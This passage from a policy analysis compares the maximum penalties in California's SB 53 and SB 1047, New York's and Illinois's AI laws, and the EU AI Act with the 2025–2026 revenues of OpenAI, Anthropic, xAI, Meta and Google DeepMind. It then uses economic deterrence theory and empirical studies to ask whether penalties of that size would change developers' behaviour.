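Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, so its accounts are the most detailed. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Just over half of the nine-month total, $16.956 billion, came in the third quarter.

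Anthropic also publishes its run-rate revenue, which was about $81 billion on 31 October. Run-rate revenue is usually recent monthly revenue multiplied by 12. Anthropic instead multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The figure rose by about 14% in October. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $67.8 billion, because it averages three months in which sales were growing. The company warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

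The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter. That comes to $40 billion a year. Reported run rates are higher. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's "annual recurring revenue" at nearly $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion for the end of November and says the figure had not changed in two months. The two reports therefore differ by about $20 billion for the end of September, probably because they use different definitions. Fortune (2026) had already cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic may not calculate their run rates the same way.

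The other three developers belong to larger groups. In the third quarter, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had total revenue of $14.6 billion (Boucher, *SpaceX Q3 2026*, 2026), and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, had $127.58 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for all of 2025.

The calculations below multiply each developer's revenue in the latest quarter by four, which gives a steadier run rate than using a single month. For Meta, they use reported annual revenue that is almost a year old. Meta's current revenue is probably higher, which would make the penalties a slightly smaller share of it than shown here.

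| Developer | Latest figure | Type | Annual revenue used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Run-rate, from one quarter | $40 billion |
| xAI (SpaceX) | $14.6 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Run-rate, from one quarter | $58.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $16.956 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Run-rate, from one quarter | $67.8 billion |
| Meta | $201 billion, 2025 | Reported annual revenue | $201 billion |
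| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | $127.58 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Run-rate, from one quarter | $510 billion |

### A worked case: $20 billion a year

Take a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion. Two formulas convert any penalty into a share of that revenue and into the time the company needs to earn it:

share of revenue = penalty ÷ annual revenue

minutes of revenue = 525,600 × penalty ÷ annual revenue

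A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of $20 billion in annual revenue. A 365-day year has 525,600 minutes, so a developer with that revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes on average (525,600 × 0.00005).

Calculating SB 1047's caps also requires a training compute cost. The table uses an assumed cost of $1 billion, near the bottom of the range given earlier for a leading model trained a year after Grok 4.

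| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| Original RAISE Act, first violation | $10 million | 0.05% | 4.4 hours |
| Original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | 0.15% | 13 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | 0.5% | 1.8 days |
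| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | 1.5% | 5.5 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

For this company, the EU maximum is 600 times SB 53's cap for one violation, but only six times SB 1047's cap for a first violation and twice its cap for a later one. The maximum penalties in California's vetoed SB 1047 were therefore much closer to the EU's than to those in the state laws that followed it.

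### The shares for each developer

The next table applies the same formula to the five developers, again assuming that training compute cost $1 billion. In practice, each model would have had its own SB 1047 cap.

| Maximum penalty | OpenAI | xAI (SpaceX) | Anthropic | Meta | Google DeepMind (Alphabet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0025% | 0.0017% | 0.0015% | 0.0005% | 0.0002% |
| $3 million | 0.0075% | 0.0051% | 0.0044% | 0.0015% | 0.0006% |
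| $10 million (original RAISE Act) | 0.025% | 0.017% | 0.015% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| $30 million (original RAISE Act) | 0.075% | 0.051% | 0.044% | 0.015% | 0.006% |
| $100 million (SB 1047, first violation) | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| $300 million (SB 1047, later violation) | 0.75% | 0.51% | 0.44% | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

In minutes of revenue and in dollars, the current laws compare as follows:

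| Developer | $1 million | $3 million | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 minutes | 39 minutes | $1.2 billion |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 9 minutes | 27 minutes | $1.75 billion |
| Anthropic | 8 minutes | 23 minutes | $2.0 billion |
| Meta | 2.6 minutes | 8 minutes | $6.0 billion |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | 1 minute | 3 minutes | $15.3 billion |

The uncertainty about OpenAI's revenue hardly matters for the American caps, because the company would earn $1 million in about 11 minutes at $50 billion a year and in under 8 minutes at $70 billion. It matters a great deal for the EU fine, which would have a maximum of $1.2 billion on the lowest of the three revenue figures and $2.1 billion on the highest.

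The Commission would use turnover in the preceding financial year instead of a run rate, so Anthropic's maximum fine would depend heavily on the date of the decision. If "preceding" means the year before the decision, as in EU competition cases, a fine imposed in December 2026 could not exceed 3% of 2025 revenue, or about $138 million. The maximum for a fine imposed in January 2027 would be 3% of 2026 revenue, or at least $1 billion, because revenue for 2026 had already reached $33.2 billion by the end of September. A decision is unlikely before 2028, so the relevant turnover will probably be from 2027 or later.

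As Anthropic has grown, the fixed $1 million cap has quickly become a smaller share of its revenue. The cap equaled 0.022% of the company's 2025 revenue, or nearly two hours of sales. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million in 8 minutes, so the share has fallen by a factor of about 15.

### Bounds for every covered company

The $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws limits how large these shares can be. For every large frontier developer, $1 million is less than 0.2% of the preceding calendar year's revenue, or under 18 hours of revenue, and $3 million is less than 0.6%, or under 53 hours. At $5 billion in revenue, the shares fall to 0.02% and 0.06%.

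An EU fine of 3 percent of revenue would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. For any company large enough to owe the main state penalty, the EU maximum is therefore at least 15 times the $1 million cap and at least five times the $3 million cap, and the gap widens as revenue grows.

These bounds apply to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates, so $1 million could still be a big share of a lab's own revenue if it has a large parent company. A company whose revenue collapses after a good year could also owe more than 0.2% of its current revenue.

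SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no revenue threshold, so they did not cap penalties as a share of a developer's revenue. Under SB 1047, a start-up with no sales could have faced a $100 million penalty after a $1 billion training run.

### When SB 1047's cap would have been higher than the EU's

For a company with turnover above €500 million, where the EU's 3% limit applies, SB 1047's cap for a first violation is higher than the EU maximum when:

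0.10 × training compute cost > 0.03 × turnover

At a 10% rate, the penalty for a first violation exceeds 3% of turnover only if the training compute cost is more than 30% of turnover. At the 30% rate for a later violation, the compute cost only has to exceed 10% of turnover.

None of the five developers is likely to be near the first of these thresholds today. To reach it at its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would have to spend more than $12 billion on computing power to train one model. For Anthropic the figure is $20.3 billion, more than the roughly $19 billion it spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. For Alphabet it is $153 billion.

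The threshold for a later violation is lower, at $4 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. A company that had just trained an unusually expensive model could plausibly have crossed it, especially if the EU fine were based on an earlier year with lower sales. For example, SB 1047's cap for a later violation involving a $1 billion model would have been $300 million, while the EU maximum based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue would have been $138 million.

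For companies with turnover below €500 million, the EU maximum is a flat €15 million. SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been higher than that whenever training cost more than €150 million. SB 1047 could therefore have been harsher than the EU law for well-funded start-ups, but the EU law would nearly always have had the higher maximum for established companies. The original RAISE Act had a similar but smaller effect, because its $30 million cap was more than 3% of turnover for any company with less than $1 billion in sales.

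### One violation and a whole year

Saying that a penalty equals 13 minutes of revenue compares the cap for one violation with a company's sales for a full year, but the penalties for several violations in that year would add up. The $4 million maximum in the earlier example is 0.01% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and the $193 million maximum from counting each day separately is about 0.5%.

The EU maximum does not increase with the number of violations, so the gap between the two laws' maximum penalties narrows as violations of SB 53 accumulate. Matching the EU maximum for OpenAI would take 1,200 violations of SB 53 at $1 million each.

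The penalty is a larger share of revenue when measured over a shorter period. OpenAI earns about $110 million a day, so $1 million is 0.9% of its revenue for the day a late report was due. Neither a day nor a year is obviously the right period, but annual revenue is a better comparison for a framework that stays unpublished for a year than for a single missed deadline.

### Group revenue and AI revenue

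The penalties in the tables are a tiny share of Alphabet's revenue mainly because Alphabet is so large, and most of its revenue comes from advertising and other services that predate its Gemini models. Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, earned $30.71 billion of Alphabet's $127.58 billion in the third quarter. $1 million is about 4 minutes of Cloud revenue, compared with about 1 minute of Alphabet's total revenue.

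Cloud revenue differs from AI revenue, though, because Google Cloud also sells ordinary storage and computing, and some of the value of Google's models appears in its search business. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI investments were driving growth in search queries, Xinhua reported. No published figure isolates the revenue from Google DeepMind's models.

SpaceX reports its AI business as a separate segment, which had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, about half of the group's total. But the segment includes money from leasing out computing power and from Cursor, a coding-software company that SpaceX acquired (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), so xAI's revenue from its own Grok models must be lower than the segment's total. Gerut also mentions reported deals with Anthropic and Google, so part of the segment's revenue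 may be another developer's expense. Using the segment's revenue instead of the group's raises the time needed to earn $1 million from 9 minutes to 17.

The American laws cap penalties at $1 million or $3 million per violation, so choosing a different revenue figure changes only the percentage. Under the EU law, it could also change the maximum fine. Because it is unclear whose turnover Article 101 covers, a SpaceX subsidiary might argue for a fine based on its own sales. If those sales equaled the AI segment's, the maximum would be about $0.9 billion, roughly half the figure in the table.

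### Revenue and profit

A fine is a larger share of a company's operating income than of its revenue, because operating income is what remains of revenue after the costs of running the business. Alphabet's operating income was $40.58 billion in the third quarter, and a fine of 3% of its revenue would take about 9% of that income.

A penalty can't be expressed as a percentage of OpenAI's operating profit, because the company had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of just over $10 billion in the same quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Any penalty would increase that loss, and investors or lenders would in effect pay it.

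Anthropic is close to breaking even on this measure. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), and another of $567 million in the third quarter. A fine of 3% of its revenue for those nine months, about $1 billion, would have increased its operating loss of $1.26 billion by almost 80%, while a $1 million penalty would have increased it by less than 0.1%. Whether penalties are compared with revenue or profit therefore matters much more for the EU fine than for the American caps, which are very small on either measure.

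Net loss is a poor guide to whether a developer could pay a penalty. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the nine months to the end of September, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment connected with financing agreements and did not leave the company short of cash. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The maximum EU fine, based on its third-quarter revenue pace, would be about $2 billion, or 1.4% of that amount. Anthropic could easily pay it despite its losses, but a company with the same revenue and little cash might struggle.

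Deterrence also depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught, so these ratios alone can't show whether a penalty deters.

### Maximums and likely fines

The ratio of 600 to 1 for the developer with $20 billion in revenue compares the highest amounts the two laws allow, and the ratio of actual payments could be very different. If the Commission used the same fractions of the cap as in the earlier EU fines other than X's, the company would pay about $8 million to $160 million, or 8 to 160 times a full $1 million penalty in California.

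But a California court might also stay well below its cap. If it imposed a $200,000 penalty, the EU fine would be 40 to 800 times as large. No case has been decided under either law, so nobody can say where in this range the real ratio will fall, but the EU fine would probably be much larger.

### One state and 27 countries

It is reasonable for the EU's maximum fine to be larger than SB 53's, because the EU's rules protect people in 27 countries and SB 53 is the law of one state. California has about 39 million people and the EU about 450 million, so scaling a $600 million maximum by population would give California a cap of about $52 million. California is richer per person, and its economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, so scaling by the size of the economy would give about $120 million. Market size therefore explains a factor of 5 to 12 in the 600-fold difference between the two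 maximums.

The tables also show state penalties as shares of worldwide revenue. If the company earned 5% of its $20 billion in California, SB 53's cap would be 0.1% of its Californian revenue instead of 0.005% of its total. The EU law bases its fines on a percentage of worldwide turnover, even though its rules protect only the European market. If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU, a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would be 15% of its EU revenue.

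Other states can add their own penalties. If all fifty states adopted a $1 million cap and all sued, the total would be $50 million. That is 0.25% of the company's revenue and a twelfth of the EU maximum.

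## Whether penalties of this size deter

Comparing a penalty with a developer's revenue shows how easily the developer could pay it, but not whether it would change the developer's behavior. A company that takes in $1 million every eight minutes still has no reason to pay a $1 million penalty to save $50,000, but it may be willing to pay one if the violation earns it $20 million.

### The economic test

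Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to get more out of it than out of other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, expressed the idea as an inequality. A company that cares only about money and doesn't mind risk breaks a rule if:

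gain > probability of paying × penalty

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. With a 25% chance of paying $1 million, it is $250,000, and the company breaks the rule if doing so is worth more than that. A company that dislikes risk is easier to deter.

The gain can be money earned or an expense avoided, such as the price of pollution control equipment that a factory never buys. The test does not include revenue. Two developers, one with $1 billion in annual revenue and one with $500 billion, might each save $100,000 by not writing a report. An expected penalty of $250,000 should deter both, although it is 500 times as large a share of the smaller company's revenue.

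Revenue affects deterrence indirectly. Releasing a model a week early is worth more to a company with more customers, so the gain from some violations grows with sales while a fixed penalty cap stays the same.

A $1 million penalty can't by itself deter a violation worth more than $1 million, even if every violator has to pay it. For smaller gains, the state can make up for a low cap by catching more violators. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this is more expensive than raising the fine, because investigators need salaries while a higher fine costs the government almost nothing. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects offenders more than the severity of the punishment. If companies respond the same way, audits and whistleblower protections could matter more than the size of the cap, at least for violations worth less than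 the cap.

Economists also study how much deterrence is desirable. Polinsky and Shavell's basic answer is to set the fine at the harm divided by the probability that the violator pays. If skipping a safety test adds $10 million to the expected harm and the company has a 25% chance of paying, the fine should be $40 million. A company that gains $19 million by skipping the test would still skip it, because the expected fine is only $10 million. On this theory it should, because its gain exceeds the harm. SB 53, however, requires large developers to follow their frameworks whatever compliance costs, so the two examples below cover only whether the penalty makes a violation unprofitable.

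### A report that costs little to write

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model without the required transparency report. The example makes four assumptions:

- The company has already tested the model, and writing and checking the report would cost $100,000.
- The report contains nothing embarrassing, so the company gains nothing else by withholding it.
- The attorney general has a 50% chance of suing and winning. This is fairly high because anyone can see that the report is missing.
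- The court imposes the full $1 million.

The expected penalty is $500,000 and the report costs $100,000, so the company should write the report. With a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty exceeds the cost of the report if the probability of being penalized is above 10%.

The weakest assumption is that the court would impose the full amount. SB 53 ties the penalty to severity, and a judge might consider a missing report about a harmless model a minor lapse. If the company anticipated a fine of $150,000, the expected penalty would be $75,000 after allowing for the chance of no enforcement, and omitting the report would save money. At $50,000, the amount used earlier for a deficient report, omitting it would save money even if enforcement were certain. Paying once would probably not end the matter, though, because the attorney general could argue that continuing to omit the report was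 a new violation.

The result also changes if the report would reveal something damaging. Suppose publishing the test results would lose the company a contract with $20 million in profit. The company then gains $20.1 million by not publishing, so a penalty capped at $1 million can't deter it even if the penalty is certain. A $1 million cap may therefore be enough to make companies publish reports they don't mind publishing, but not the reports regulators most need.

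### A test that delays a release by a week

Now suppose a developer promised in its framework to run a certain test before every release. The test would delay a new model by a week, and the company considers skipping it. Its gain is the profit it would otherwise lose:

gain = annual revenue × increase from the new model × 7/365 × profit margin × share of delayed sales lost for good

The base case uses the earlier comparison's developer, which has $20 billion in annual revenue. It assumes that the new model raises revenue by 10%, that half of the extra revenue is profit after the cost of running the model, and that the company never recovers any of the week's sales. It leaves out the cost of the test itself. The gain is then $19.2 million.

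Outsiders can't see whether a company ran an internal test, so the assumed probability of paying a penalty is 25%, lower than for a missing report. If the court treats the lapse as one violation and imposes the full $1 million, the expected penalty is $250,000. The gain from the violation is 77 times that amount. At the same probability, the penalty would have to be about $77 million to deter it.

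These numbers are all guesses, so the table varies them to show which ones matter. Any number not listed in a row keeps its base-case value.

| Assumption changed | Gain | Expected penalty | Does the penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | $19.2 million | $250,000 | No |
| The company is certain to pay | $19.2 million | $1 million | No |
| The new model raises revenue by only 1% | $1.9 million | $250,000 | No |
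| The company's revenue is $500 million | $480,000 | $250,000 | No |
| The company loses only 5% of the delayed sales for good | $960,000 | $250,000 | No |
| It loses only 5% of the sales and is certain to pay | $960,000 | $1 million | Yes, barely |
| The test costs $200,000 but causes no delay | $200,000 | $250,000 | Yes, barely |
| The court finds 100 violations and imposes $1 million for each | $19.2 million | $25 million | Yes |

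The share of sales lost for good is the most debatable input. A customer who waits a week and then subscribes costs the developer little more than a week's interest on the payment. But if a competitor releases its own model during that week, some customers may leave permanently, and the loss could be much larger than a week's sales. The gain could therefore be far below or far above $19 million.

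Keeping a test from delaying the release is a more reliable way to get a developer to run it than modestly raising the penalty. If the developer can run the test while it prepares the release in other ways, a $1 million penalty is roughly enough to deter it from skipping the test. A developer that can't do this could still legally drop the test from its framework, and a higher cap wouldn't stop it.

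In the same example, the EU maximum of $600 million at a 25% probability is an expected penalty of $150 million, which easily exceeds the gain. But the earlier estimate of a likely EU fine for this company was $8 million to $160 million, which gives an expected penalty of $2 million to $40 million. Whether the EU fine deters depends on how large a fine within that range the company expects from the Commission.

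Under the earlier assumption about training cost, SB 1047's cap for a first violation would have been $100 million, but it would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the developer saw a 1% chance that the skipped test would lead to harm and a penalty, the expected penalty would have been at most $1 million. That would still have been too low to deter the company in this case, even though the cap was 100 times as high as SB 53's.

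### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

The deterrent effect of a much larger penalty would have a different limit, because a company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage and who treats the liability as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call such a person "judgment-proof." Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety.

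In Shavell's model, society wants to minimize the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

cost of precautions + probability of accident × harm

A company whose assets are smaller than the harm minimizes a different sum:

cost of precautions + probability of accident × assets

Suppose an AI developer has $150 billion in assets and its model could cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. A $500 million precaution would reduce the probability of the catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.4%. The precaution is worth its cost to society because it lowers the expected harm by $1 billion. But even if there were no legal cap on what courts could make the company pay, it could pay no more than its $150 billion in assets. The precaution would therefore lower its expected payment by only $150 million, so the company would save money by not taking it.

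The problem is less severe when the company owes money only if it was careless. In the example, taking the precaution would then free the company from all liability. Its expected payment would fall from $750 million (0.5% of $150 billion) to zero, which is worth $500 million. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have worked partly in this way. But a company with $50 billion in assets would save only $250 million and would still skip the precaution.

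A statutory cap creates the same problem at a much lower dollar amount. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework is at most $1 million per violation, whether the violation causes no harm or a trillion-dollar disaster. Other laws may add damages, but the company can pay those only up to the value of its assets.

Shavell considered several remedies and found a drawback in each:

- Compulsory liability insurance makes a company pay for expected harm through its premiums. But if the insurer can't observe how careful the company is, an insured company may take even fewer precautions.
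- A minimum level of assets keeps out companies that couldn't pay. It also keeps out some that would willingly pay for the expected harm they cause.
- Making parent companies liable helps if they have money and can control the subsidiary. SB 1047's rule on corporate structure served a similar purpose.
- Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing left to lose financially, but prisons are costly.
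- Safety rules that apply before any accident avoid the problem of assets, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

Insurers would find AI catastrophes particularly hard to cover, because they have almost no past losses to calculate a premium from. There is a similar lack of knowledge about what safety rules should require, which is one reason SB 53 lets developers write their own.

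These models describe individuals. Shavell (2005) expected many, but not all, of their conclusions to hold for firms. One difference is that a company's managers choose its precautions while its shareholders bear most of the loss.

### Whether a small fine can make things worse

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which a small fine appeared to do harm, whereas the economic test implies that a penalty too small to deter is merely useless. Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers began to fine parents 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late to collect a child. The other four charged no fine. The monthly fee for day care was 1,400 shekels.

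| Average late pickups per center per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centers dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that the fine led parents to think 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Before the fine, parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the center would exclude their child.

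A similar program in France had the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied 32 after-school centers in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, where the town began to fine late parents in 2013. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents, explained how lateness affected the staff, and based the fine on the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort, so a fine of a few euros was not the worst penalty parents could face. Because the town introduced all of these measures together, the comparison can't show which of them worked.

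Before SB 53, a company that broke a public safety commitment couldn't be sure how regulators, customers or employees would react. If the attorney general regularly settled violations for a small sum and did nothing else, executives could start to treat that sum as the price of breaking a commitment, as the Haifa parents did with the fine for late pickup.

That is unlikely at present, because the law leaves the state's other remedies in place, and California's suit against OpenAI shows developers that they could face worse than a $1 million penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini also didn't claim that every fine has this effect. They considered their fine relatively small but not insignificant, and supposed that a very large one would have stopped parents from arriving late.

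### What fines did to polluters

Companies are a closer comparison than parents. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for the 423 violations in the data, or roughly $2,700 per violation.

Even so, Shimshack and Ward estimated that one more of these fines reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was willing to act. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

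Even a small first penalty under SB 53 could influence the whole industry if AI developers respond as paper mills did. But the mills had to report their emissions every month, and a regulator could compare each number with a legal limit. Inspectors visited about once a year, and employees who falsified a report risked prison. An AI developer's framework rarely contains anything so easy to check. A week's lead over a competitor may be worth far more to a developer than a mill saves by exceeding its limit. The study also left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, and many SB 53 violations resemble those errors more closely than they resemble pollution.

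Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of fines that regulators imposed, not the effect of the maximum fine allowed. They cite an earlier study by Stafford, who found that hazardous waste violations decreased after the maximum penalty rose. This is some evidence that a higher maximum can itself deter violations, although Stafford had no data on enforcement.

Research on corporate crime in general gives less support to relying on penalties alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies, covering laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections) and combinations of these. Only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies on its own, and not in every type of study, whereas combinations did so consistently.

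The studies cover many industries and define corporate crime in different ways, so their findings don't show how a particular cap would affect an AI company. They suggest that raising SB 53's cap would work better if combined with regular checks. Illinois's yearly audits will provide such checks, but SB 53 has no routine inspections.

### How much a damaged reputation costs

Getting caught can cost a company far more than the penalty, so a fuller version of the test is:

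gain > probability of getting caught × (penalty + other losses)

In the example of the skipped test, the other losses would have to reach about $76 million to deter the developer. If the company were worth $400 billion, that would be about 0.02% of its value. Even a slight loss of trust among customers or investors could therefore be enough to deter the developer when the penalty alone would not.

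For accounting fraud, reputational losses are very large. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 federal enforcement actions for false financial records that began between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, but the firms lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. The researchers attributed about a quarter of that loss to investors correcting the inflated price, 9% to expected legal penalties and two-thirds to lost reputation. They estimated that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

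Polluters, by contrast, seem to lose little beyond their legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as they paid in legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate loss of reputation. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the average fall was 0.62%, and it was larger when the eventual fine or damage award was larger. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and again found no significant reputational penalty, including in newer data.

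The difference likely depends on whether the people harmed do business with the company. Accounting fraud harms investors and others who do, and they can refuse to deal with it again or demand better terms. Pollution mostly harms people who were never its customers, so they can't respond in that way.

AI safety violations can harm customers or third parties. A developer that misleads business customers about its models' security harms people who can switch to a competitor, so its reputational losses might resemble those from fraud. If it conceals that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger is mainly to strangers, and its customers may keep using a product that works well for them. The threat of reputational losses may therefore protect the public least against the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

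Multiplying SB 53's cap by 7.5 would be a poor way to estimate a developer's total loss, because the ratio is an average for a different offense and reputational losses have no fixed relationship to the penalty. The fraud study also covers only firms that regulators caught, so it can't show how many others profited from undiscovered violations.

### The argument over the caps

Critics call penalties of this size a cost of doing business. This criticism is strongest for deliberate violations during a race to release a model. The developer knows the largest possible penalty in advance, can weigh it against a gain many times greater, and may never get caught. Public pressure doesn't deter violations that the public can't see. It is also weaker when the likely victims are people who have no dealings with the developer, and in the pollution studies, companies that faced small legal penalties also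 tended to lose little market value.

Defenders reply that the penalty was never meant to do all the work. Its purpose is to turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, and several other pressures then become stronger:

- An employee who reports a danger has legal protection, which raises the chance that a hidden violation comes to light.
- The attorney general can argue that a violation of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under the UCL.
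- Customers can require compliance with the law in their contracts, and investors can ask about violations before they buy shares.
- Directors have a personal reason to pay attention. Karpoff, Lee and Martin note that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware can be personally liable if the company doesn't comply with the law.

Some defenders, like the bill's sponsors, also judge the law by the evidence it produces for later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, adds that this approach lets government bodies verify what companies tell them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a penalty is large enough if it gets companies to publish and report what the law requires.

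Defenders and critics are partly talking about different violations. The defenders have the better argument about missing public documents, because a developer usually gains little by leaving one out, and journalists, watchdogs and customers can all notice the omission. But when a developer skips a test or conceals a result, the pressures that defenders describe begin only after someone finds out, and must then outweigh a gain that may be worth tens of millions of dollars, so the critics' argument is stronger there.

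If California loses its case against OpenAI, the cap will matter more, because developers will have less reason to fear the older laws.

### Signs of changed conduct under SB 53

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is early, mixed evidence of what SB 53 has changed. The company published the framework the law requires, which let the Midas Project compare OpenAI's releases with specific written commitments. But if the group's allegations are correct, the law did not get the company to follow that framework.

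The economic test doesn't explain this well. OpenAI had already tested the models, so assigning and publishing the missing risk tiers would probably have cost little, and a $1 million penalty should have been enough to prompt it. The company may have expected no penalty, or it may have sincerely believed it was complying, as it has said publicly. A higher cap might have made its lawyers read the framework more carefully, but it would not have settled what the framework meant.

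SB 53's influence is also hard to separate from that of the EU's rules on systemic risk, which apply to many of the same models. SB 53 may have changed little at companies that, like Anthropic, said they already followed the practices it requires. If the law mainly stops competition from eroding those practices, comparing developers' conduct before and after it would show no change.

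## Other ways to set the amount

A legislature that finds $1 million too low can raise the amount or change what it is based on. Each possible basis suits some violations and fits others badly. Applying all of them to one case is the easiest way to see this.

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in annual revenue releases a model and withholds a required risk report for 60 days. The report describes a weakness that would have put some customers off. By withholding it, the company keeps 1% of its sales that it would otherwise have lost during those days, and half of that revenue is profit:

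gain = $20 billion × 60/365 × 1% × 50% = $16.4 million

The company has a 50% chance of having to pay, as in the earlier example of a missing public report. A penalty therefore deters it only if the amount is more than $32.9 million, which is twice the gain.

| Base | Calculation | Total | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $1 million | $1 million | No |
| Fixed sum indexed to inflation | $1 million after ten years at 3% | $1.3 million | No |
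| Disgorgement | The gain | $16.4 million | No |
| Multiple of the gain | 3 × $16.4 million | $49 million | Yes |
| Fixed daily penalty | 60 × $1 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Daily share of revenue | 60 × 5% of average daily revenue | $164 million | Yes |
| Share of annual revenue | 3% × $20 billion | $600 million | Yes |

The totals assume that a court imposes the maximum and counts one violation, except where the formula counts days. Disgorgement has no such maximum, because the court orders the company to give up whatever it finds the company gained. SB 1047's penalty of 10% of training compute cost would have been $100 million for a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, but only if the missing report had led to harm or an imminent threat.

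### Fixed and indexed sums

A fixed sum is the easiest to apply because the court doesn't need the company's accounts or an estimate of its profits. The company also knows in advance how much it could owe. This is a weakness as well, because a company that stands to gain more than $1 million can treat the penalty as a known cost.

Inflation slowly reduces the value of a fixed cap. At 3% a year, $1 million will buy in ten years what about $744,000 buys today. Indexing the cap to consumer prices would prevent this and is hard to object to. A federal law of 1990, strengthened in 2015, already requires agencies to adjust most of their civil penalties every year. But indexing would do almost nothing to help the cap keep up with the growth of AI companies. The $1 million cap shrank about 15-fold as a share of Anthropic's revenue in roughly a year, and a 3% increase would have made no noticeable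 difference.

### A share of revenue

A penalty set as a percentage of revenue rises as the company grows, without new legislation. EU law usually sets fines this way. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, recommends civil penalties for the United States "tied to global annual revenue that escalate with repeated violations". The published summary gives no percentage.

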